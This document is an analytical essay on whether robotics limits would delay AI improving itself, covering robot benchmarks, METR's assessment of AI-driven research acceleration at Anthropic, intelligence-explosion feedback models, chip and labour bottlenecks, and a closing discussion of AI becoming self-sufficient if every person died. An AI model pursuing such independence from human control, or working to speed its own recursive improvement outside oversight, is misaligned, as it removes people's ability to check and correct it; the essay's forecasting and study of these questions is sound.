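These race results are among the best measurements in robotics, because the public can watch and a clock decides the result. But they cover only a narrow part of locomotion. They don't measure whether a robot can stop safely, which it would need to do to be of much use in a warehouse. The winning sprinter and several of its rivals crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line. Staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

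A running track also removes most of the difficulty of moving around, because it is flat, the route is known and nothing gets in the way. Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress would show in "warehouses and factories where humanoids do work autonomously for hours". No event in Beijing lasted that long. The Games are strong evidence that robots can balance and coordinate their legs at high speed, but much weaker evidence that they can cross an untidy bedroom.

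### How robots learn to use their hands

Robots' progress with their hands is harder to measure because there is no equivalent of the 100 metres. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in Robohub in October 2026 that no robot could reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. A shirt may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under something else, and picking up one corner moves the rest. Fung contrasts this with sprinting, where the finish line does not change shape.

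Most current attempts at general-purpose manipulation use a *vision-language-action model*. This is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words, such as "fold the shirt", and produces movements. Engineers usually build one in three steps:

1. They start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. It can recognise a shirt and knows roughly what folding means, but it has never moved anything.
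2. People operate robots by remote control and carry out many tasks. The robot records what its cameras saw, where its joints were and what the operator did at each moment.
3. The engineers train the model to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction. On a real robot, the model predicts a short burst of movement, the robot carries it out, and the model looks again.

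This is learning by imitation. It needs no score, which helps with tasks such as folding, where a scoring rule is hard to write. But skilled operators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. When the robot's hand drifts slightly out of place, the camera shows a scene a little different from anything in training. The next prediction is then slightly worse, and the errors can build on each other.

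Small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose that folding a basket of clothes takes 20 separate actions and that a robot gets each one right 97% of the time. If it cannot correct a mistake, it will finish the basket only 54% of the time, because 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54. A robot with the same hands can do far better if it notices when a sleeve has slipped and picks it up again.

Google DeepMind's paper *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports results for 20 short tasks drawn from its model's training data. Without any extra training, the model succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them. After further training on thousands of demonstrations, it succeeded 79% of the time on average on longer and more delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox. It never failed at one of these, packing a lunch box, even though the task took more than two minutes.

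The model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight new tasks after at most 100 demonstrations of each, which take an hour or less to record. Physical Intelligence's robots similarly needed a few hours of extra data for each household challenge.

The *Gemini Robotics* figures date from March 2025, and newer models are surely better. But a robot's chances of success still depend heavily on whether somebody has recently shown it the task, while a language model can often give a good answer when asked for something it has never done. An 80% success rate would be impressive in a laboratory, but a robot with that rate would mishandle ten plates out of 50 when putting them away.

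A skill learned by one robot can't be copied directly to a robot with a different body. Fung compares a laundry machine with rigid arms, overhead cameras and special grippers to a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The fixed arms can reach across a table without risk of falling, while the humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to stay upright. Knowledge of where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be can carry over, but each robot has to learn its own movements. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot to find out how much robots can learn from one another.

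### What a good video can hide

Most people have seen robots' hands at work only in companies' videos, which Newman considers a poor guide to what the robots can do. A clip may show the one success in 100 attempts. The company may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot cannot do, or edited the film so that the robot seems faster and more reliable than it is. Language models are easier to judge because anyone can use ChatGPT, while the public has no equivalent robot to try. Newman thinks the Games are valuable because teams cannot pick their best attempt. The few videos he had watched included both impressive feats and spectacular failures.

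The first obstacle on his list is the hand. A human hand can move in about two dozen independent ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. A few robot hands can move in 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But the sensors do not survive heavy use, and no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human one.

Controlling such a hand may be as difficult as building it. To tighten a bolt in a cramped space, a robot has to find a workable grip and plan a series of movements that fit the space. If it is handling something soft or floppy, the object can shift suddenly, and the robot has to react at once.

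Vision is on the list too, although machines have been good at recognising objects for more than a decade. A working robot must also pick out one object from a crowded shelf, judge where to grip it, and see where it can step without knocking something over.

Newman then discusses planning, which is needed for small tasks such as reaching a spice bottle at the back of the cupboard or choosing the order in which to clear a floor. Larger jobs, such as plumbing a bathroom, need longer plans, and plans have to change when a bolt is stuck or a child runs into the kitchen. A robot also needs knowledge specific to its workplace, such as whether a nursing home resident's uneven step is normal or a sign of an approaching fall.

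These last obstacles have more to do with planning and using context than with muscles or joints. Language models are improving quickly at both, which may solve part of the problem for robots. Touch and durable hands are different, because progress in mathematics won't by itself make a sensor last longer in daily use. A better AI might design a better sensor, but someone would still have to build it and test it until it wore out.

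Some of Newman's obstacles also depend on the choice of body. A robot on wheels can carry more weight than a humanoid and is less likely to fall, which eases the problems of strength, endurance and power, but it cannot climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. Those limits may be acceptable in a factory, but they would not be in a two-storey house.

### Would more data be enough?

In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a large language model. He calls robots' shortage of data the "100,000-year data gap".

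Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 126 million words in a year and 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model. The million robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment would take less than one year to play if each lasted half a minute.

Collecting the missing data by remote control would be slow, because an hour of operation produces an hour of data. Ten thousand people each operating a robot for eight hours every day would need 30 years to record 100,000 years of movement. A million robots already at work could do it in about four months. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful, and they may not become useful without the data.

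Roboticists disagree about how to proceed. Some expect larger networks trained on far more demonstrations to give robots general skill, much as scaling up worked for language models. Goldberg doubts this will happen soon. He recommends using conventional engineering, with explicit models of geometry and physics, to build robots reliable enough to sell for particular jobs. Those robots can then gather data while doing paid work, as self-driving taxis and parcel-sorting machines already do.

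The 100,000-year figure probably overstates the problem. An hour of reading and an hour of movement don't contain equivalent amounts of information, and nobody knows how much robot data general skill would take. A vision-language-action model has also already learned from the web what shirts and cupboards are. This head start seems to help a lot, since 100 demonstrations are often enough for a new short task. But collecting an extra hour of data for every new task is no substitute for a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Optimists have not yet shown that more data would produce that ability, though Goldberg's estimate doesn't rule it out.

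### Two tests of things people find easy

Some tests give machines tasks that are easy for people but need no body. These tests help separate problems with perception and learning from problems with motors and hands.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built them from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on the first try, but their average fell to 86% when each model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question.

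Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. This would be expected if the models misread the pictures, since thinking longer does not correct a wrong first impression.

The 73% is a share of the mistakes, and the best models made few. The questions were also chosen because models had made mistakes on them, which is the kind of selection Narayanan warned about. But small error rates matter more in a robot than in a chatbot. If tidying a room took 200 visual judgements and a robot got 97% of them right, it would still make six mistakes, and one of them might lead it to break a glass. So machines can catch up with people on the original version of a visual task, as they did with naming objects after 2012, and still make basic perceptual errors more than a decade later.

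Results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, suggest a different conclusion. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation released them in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

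AI systems went from almost total failure in March to a high score eight months later, so the March result did not reflect a deep human advantage in exploring unfamiliar situations. Astra's two scores differed by 30 points, which suggests that some of the remaining weakness came from how the test connected the model to the games.

The games are easier to learn from than a kitchen, though, because a computer can run them quickly, restart them after every failure and tell exactly when a player has won. Developers can also make as many similar games as they like for practice. The rapid improvement shows how short a gap can be under these conditions, but it is not a good reason to expect laundry to take eight months as well. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that even such conditions don't guarantee rapid progress, because errors of perception have been slow to disappear although pictures are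 plentiful and easy to test on.

### Why "locomotion" is the wrong word

By late 2026, humanoid robots could run both 100 metres and 21 kilometres faster than any person in history, so moving on two legs was no longer a plausible source of delay by itself. This made walking a misleading shorthand for all the physical skills that are hard for machines, though discussions of Moravec's paradox often use it that way.

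For robots, the remaining difficulty in getting around is mostly seeing and deciding where it is safe to step, what might fall over and when to stop. Using their hands once they arrive is harder. They need to feel whether a grip is slipping, handle unfamiliar objects, notice their own mistakes and work for hours without help. Fung proposes measuring robots on these last abilities, but such results are still scarce compared with race times.

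"Manipulation" is a better label than "locomotion" but is still too narrow, because a robot with perfect hands would also need good perception and the judgement to recover from surprises. These abilities may arrive at different times. Factory robots can do without much of the flexibility needed in a home, because parts turn up in predictable positions. Whether a lack of physical skill could hold back AI therefore depends on which of these abilities the work of improving AI would require, and on the setting in which that work would be done.

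## Does improving AI require physical skill?

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, takes place mostly on computers. A researcher thinks of a change to an algorithm or training method, codes it, runs an experiment and interprets the result. The work also includes choosing which lines of research to pursue and keeping the machines running.

| Part of AI R&D | Example | Does it need a body? |
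|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Thinking of a new way to score a model's answers during training | No |
| Code | Writing the program that does the scoring | No |
| Experiments | Training two small models, one with the new scoring and one without | No, once the chips are in place |
| Analysis | Working out why one model did better | No |
| Choice of direction | Deciding which projects get the most chips | No, unless good judgement depends on physical experience |
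| Upkeep of machines | Replacing a failed chip or a faulty cable | Yes |

A few other tasks at AI companies require physical work, such as testing robots or trying out a model's advice in a biology laboratory. But a model can become much better at designing training methods without any of them.

Chips in large clusters fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled almost all of these stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Technicians still had to replace the broken parts, but a training run doesn't have to wait for them if there are spare machines.

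The amount of repair work depends much more on the number of chips than on the pace of research. Chips in a busy data centre already run day and night, so if AI made researchers ten times as productive, the same chips would run different experiments and break about as often as before.

### Judgement without hands-on experience

It is harder to say whether choosing a research direction requires physical skill. Toner's senior chemist can give good advice over a video call because he spent decades handling apparatus. AI researchers also develop intuitions through experience, such as a sense of which results from a small model will hold for a large one. But they get that experience by running experiments on computers, which an AI can do without a robot.

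Current models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation requires no physical skill, so the models must have lacked something else.

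### What one slow part does to the whole

Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest, has an exact form:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI accelerates, *k* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the work as a whole becomes.

In the earlier example of a 100-day project, five days of work are done at human speed. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times faster, rather than instantly, that work takes 9.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5. The project is therefore about 6.9 times as fast, well short of the limit of 20.

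If 20 days of a 100-day project stay at human speed and AI does the rest ten times faster than people, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its share a hundred times faster than people, the project would still be only about 4.8 times as fast, and no increase in AI speed could take it past five. Cutting the slow part from 20 days to five would speed up the project more, even with the slower AI.

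The formula gives the right answer only if *p* is a share of elapsed time, not of hours worked. If the five slow days consist of repairs, five technicians working at once might finish them in one day, which would cut the project to 10.5 days and raise the speed-up to 9.5. If research continued on spare machines during the repairs, the repairs would add no time. A company can therefore employ many technicians without their work slowing its research.

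Other delays are harder to shorten by dividing the work among more people. A training run that needs a month on the available chips takes a month regardless of how many people monitor it.

Researchers can also change what work they do, while the formula describes a project whose tasks are fixed. Once code takes less time to write, it makes sense to write more of it and to try ideas that were previously too much trouble. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI's help they were trying far more ideas.

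### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

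Faster coding alone would not get that far. A reader commenting on a model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa explained why, using an example in which half of working time goes to tasks other than coding. If coding took no time but each piece of code still needed its usual amount of other work, people could spend all their time on that other work and produce at most twice as much code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that gives cleaner evidence about a much narrower question. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares one AI with another, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger. However, success on this task could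 be measured by timing the script, and many research questions have no such clear measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also estimated how much faster Anthropic's models themselves are improving. To do this, its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of the company's employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

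Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised if the speedup had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

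That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. The benchmark data alone would support a belief in some acceleration, but not much confidence in a doubling.

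According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than they should.

Anthropic's estimates were not far from METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

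METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this figure very uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train its models, did not cause Anthropic's speedup.

People still do essential parts of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

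In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) writes that the models speeding up research at Anthropic could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not run a successful medium-sized internet business. Linch takes this as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like work that requires all-round ability. The speedup shows that models can greatly accelerate a company's research even if they lack many ordinary human abilities, including any ability to use hands. It is weaker evidence that AI could do the whole job without those abilities, because Anthropic's staff could supply whatever the models lacked.

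### When a software loop accelerates

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to help produce the next one sooner. Doubling the speed of research isn't enough, because research could continue at that pace for years without getting any faster.

In a 2025 Forethought report on this question, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth worked out when this feedback loop would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, but discoveries get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop accelerates if software quality more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is the number of times software quality doubles per doubling of cumulative effort, the condition is *r* > 1.

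To see why, imagine that AI researchers take 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done. With *r* = 1.5, the software is then 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as good. Doubling the total again requires twice as much work, but if the better software makes the AI workforce 2.8 times as productive, this takes only about 8.5 months. The third doubling takes six months, and the fourth just over four.

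With *r* = 0.5, the workforce is only 1.4 times as productive, so the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

A small difference in *r* therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown. The calculation also simplifies reality by keeping *r* constant. If *r* stayed above 1, the periods would shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good within a few years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches whatever limits it has.

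### The objection that experiments need chips

Davidson and Eth's condition is too easy to meet if researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would have ten times as many ideas but could not run ten times as many experiments. They could try to compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully, running smaller ones or stopping unpromising ones early. How much this would help depends on how well labour can replace computing power.

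Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At an elasticity of zero, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips are useless. At higher values, one can increasingly stand in for the other. If the two start out equally important, ten times as much labour on the same chips has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
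|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would mean labour could replace chips quite well. When they instead allowed for the growing size of the leading models, it was about zero, which would mean labour could hardly replace chips at all.

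The second calculation assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. A company may have far more chips than it did five years ago and still be able to run only a few experiments at that scale, because the models have grown too. Which calculation is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, and ten years of figures from four companies is too little data to tell.

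An elasticity of 1 would be a middle case, and it makes the condition for an explosion stricter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the chips fixed, doubling labour then raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To compensate, *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1.

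Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, used a similar model to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling in overall progress and works backwards:

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, which did not speed up. Better algorithms must therefore account for the whole increase. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
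2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

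Amdahl's law can also explain the same numbers. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments and AI makes them 12 times as fast in the other half, research overall goes 1.85 times as fast, which is also about double. But under this explanation the speed-up can never exceed a factor of two, whereas in Cotra's model another tenfold gain in labour would make algorithms improve about three times faster again. Today's figures fit both explanations. A second doubling without faster growth in computing power would be strong evidence against the Amdahl's law explanation.

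Anthropic's supply of chips grew substantially during this period. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. METR's estimate therefore doesn't directly test whether software progress could accelerate on existing chips.

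Tadepalli thinks much of what METR credited to AI was due to research compute. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the gain in labour, then labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect in Greenblatt's model. AI's own share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

Tadepalli infers this increase from what a sensible company would do, but Anthropic may have been unable to move chips away from training and customers quickly enough. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. But a loop running on a fixed number of chips would not get the part of the gain that came from adding chips.

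### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, a response to METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) found strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He found only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after that point.

To judge the chance of an intelligence explosion, he divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

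The evidence is strongest for the part of the loop in which better AI provides more labour. Benchmark scores rose moderately, while the amount of useful research work that AI could do rose greatly, and Davidson now thinks this part is much stronger than he had believed.

For the stage from labour to effort, he argues that progress roughly doubled while only labour grew faster than before. This would rule out a view he has seen some economists defend, that research can never go faster than its supply of computing power allows. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them.

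Davidson's argument here depends on his assumption that growth in the supply of computing power did not speed up. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly increased the share of its chips used for experiments, then labour and research compute rose together, and the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour could do alone.

The evidence changed his mind least about the stage where effort produces better AI. Some recent progress came from research becoming more productive, for example through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that has made models better at mathematics and code. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has to believe that ordinary research has become more productive instead, so doubting one stage means having more confidence in the other.

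The three stages can be combined into one condition. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the number of times each stage's output doubles when its input doubles. The loop accelerates if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

Invented values of 1.5 for the stage from AI to labour, 0.55 for labour to effort and 1.2 for effort to better AI multiply to 0.99, so progress would stay fast but not quite accelerate. If the value for labour to effort were 0.65, the product would be 1.17 and progress would accelerate. A very strong result at one stage therefore can't establish that an explosion is coming, because a weakness at another stage can cancel it.

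Davidson thinks the outcome "still could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and he doubts society could cope with that.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early shortage of computing power, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Informed forecasters underestimated how much AI would help with research, which is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of where it will stop helping.

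### How much of the delay argument survives

The claim that AI research requires physical skill now looks weak. The clearest example of such a skill is maintaining machines, which people already do. In the formula for when the loop can start, human labor has always been available as a substitute for this skill, so AI's inability to replace a cable cannot delay the start.

Maintaining hardware could still slow the loop of AI improving AI once it has started, but probably not by much, because technicians can work in parallel and repair some machines while research continues on others.

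Anthropic's researchers still do part of the work, so AI evidently lacks something that the full loop needs. It seems to lack judgement about vaguely defined goals and the ability to take charge of the most important parts of model training. A robot body would provide neither. These abilities might be hard for machines for the same underlying reason that walking is, but that is a separate claim, and the fact that AI research takes place on computers doesn't refute it.

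Computing power may be the more immediate constraint. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the software loop will slow until researchers have more chips, and making chips does take physical work.

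## Would chips, factories and real-world experiments hold AI back?

Engineers design AI chips on computers, but every later stage involves heavy equipment and people to look after it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each chip needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), stacks of fast memory, and packaging that joins the two. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. A shortage of any one part holds up the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI also found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025.

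The finished chips go into data centres. The largest ones need about a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that one takes about two years to build.

Chip factories (fabs) can't operate at scale without a steady supply of workers with cleanroom skills and experience, according to Karsten and Koslosky's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). Data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling-system installers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says industry leaders increasingly see labour as a binding constraint, as much as chips and power. Other workers mine the raw materials, put up the buildings and connect the power lines.

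### What AI could speed up without robots

Researchers at Forethought divide the hardware loop into two parts, chip technology and chip production. Improving the technology depends mostly on thinking, and AI can do it to get more computing power out of the same factories. AI can also expand production by building more factories and the machines that go in them, which is mostly physical work.

| Stage | What AI could speed up without robots | What still needs hands |
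|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nearly all of it | Testing sample chips |
| Fabrication, memory and packaging | Finding better machine settings, diagnosing faults | Building fabs, installing and repairing machines |
| Data centres | Layout, ordering, scheduling | Wiring, plumbing, installing and replacing chips |
| Electricity | Planning the grid, designing power stations | Building power stations and lines |

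Improving chip designs is a slower way to advance AI research than improving software. An AI can test a new training method as soon as it has written the code, but a new chip design doesn't help AI research until a fab makes the chips and someone installs them. Even if AI cut the design work from a year to a day, the chips would still take as long to manufacture.

### How fast computing power grows now

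The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth in raw computing power understates how much more work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The 4.6 figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

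The industry achieved all this with almost no general-purpose robots, so computing power can grow quickly without them. It is harder to say how long that growth can last. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance every year. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must therefore be growing by roughly 70% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7). At that rate, it rises tenfold in a little over four years. Chips could keep improving, but spending can't grow this fast for long before AI takes up a large part of the economy.

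The chip industry can now grow by drawing money, materials and workers from the rest of the economy. Once it is too big for that, computing power can grow only about as fast as chips improve and the wider economy expands, and the number of available workers limits the economy. A lack of robots is therefore more likely to slow the growth of computing power some years from now than today.

### People as the hands

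AI that can't do physical work can tell people how to do it. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. People could then do the work without any progress in robotics, which makes the delay argument much weaker. But the number of workers is limited, and they need training and can only work at human speed.

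The US chip industry may need nearly 189,000 more workers by the end of the decade and fail to fill as many as 157,000 of those jobs, according to research cited in Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem*. McKinsey's older *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* estimated that only about 1,000 new technicians were joining the industry each year, while demand would rise by 75,000 by 2029. At that rate, filling those jobs would take 75 years. It is unlikely to take that long, because such forecasts assume that recruitment carries on much as before. If chips became far more valuable, companies would raise wages, and they could hire from the many office workers who would presumably have lost their jobs to AI by then.

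AI could help most with training. An apprentice has to learn what to do and how to do it with their hands, and AI could explain much of what to do through an earpiece. But it can only pass on what it knows. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Lee published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR replied that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a generally capable AI could work out much of it by trial and error.

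Even with good instructions, a person cannot lay pipe much faster than a skilled plumber does. A company can hire more plumbers, but only so many fit in one building, and some jobs have to wait for others to finish. Better planning might take many months off the two years needed to build a large data centre, but it would not cut the time to two weeks.

### What an automated economy could do

If robots replaced people in every physical job, the economy could make its own workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

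Binder uses these records to calculate how long a set of factories, mines, power stations and robots would need to build a complete copy of itself. With 402 industries and American production methods from 2017, it would take roughly a year, or well under two years allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of the total. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

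An annual doubling is slower than the current growth in AI computing power, which doubles every nine months. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Binder counts physical output at a fixed level of technology, while Epoch AI's figure includes improvements in chips. Still, robots would not necessarily make computing power grow faster than it does now. They would mainly let it keep growing after the chip industry had run out of workers and money to take from the rest of the economy.

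Binder expects the change to begin slowly, because few suitable robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. He calculates that even if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Binder argues that a few jobs only people can do would not matter much. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. That is a little over four doublings, which would take four or five years on his figures.

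The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if workers are interchangeable. Lee objects that the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine, and an unemployed accountant in Ohio is far away and may not have the skills. Some industries would reach their limit well before the 20-fold mark, and a shortage in one of them could hold up the others, as packaging held up AI chips. Higher wages would ease the problem but would take time to work.

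### Are robots' bodies or their brains holding them back?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence. She considers AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep their power plants running, repair their machines and go on expanding their own population even if every person died. She thinks it more likely than not that AI will reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

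They disagree partly about whether hardware or software is holding robots back. Companies already make thousands of humanoids that aren't very useful, and Cotra suspects this is mainly because their software is poor. If so, a sudden improvement in AI would make all the existing robots useful at once. If the hardware is the problem, companies would first have to design and manufacture better robots.

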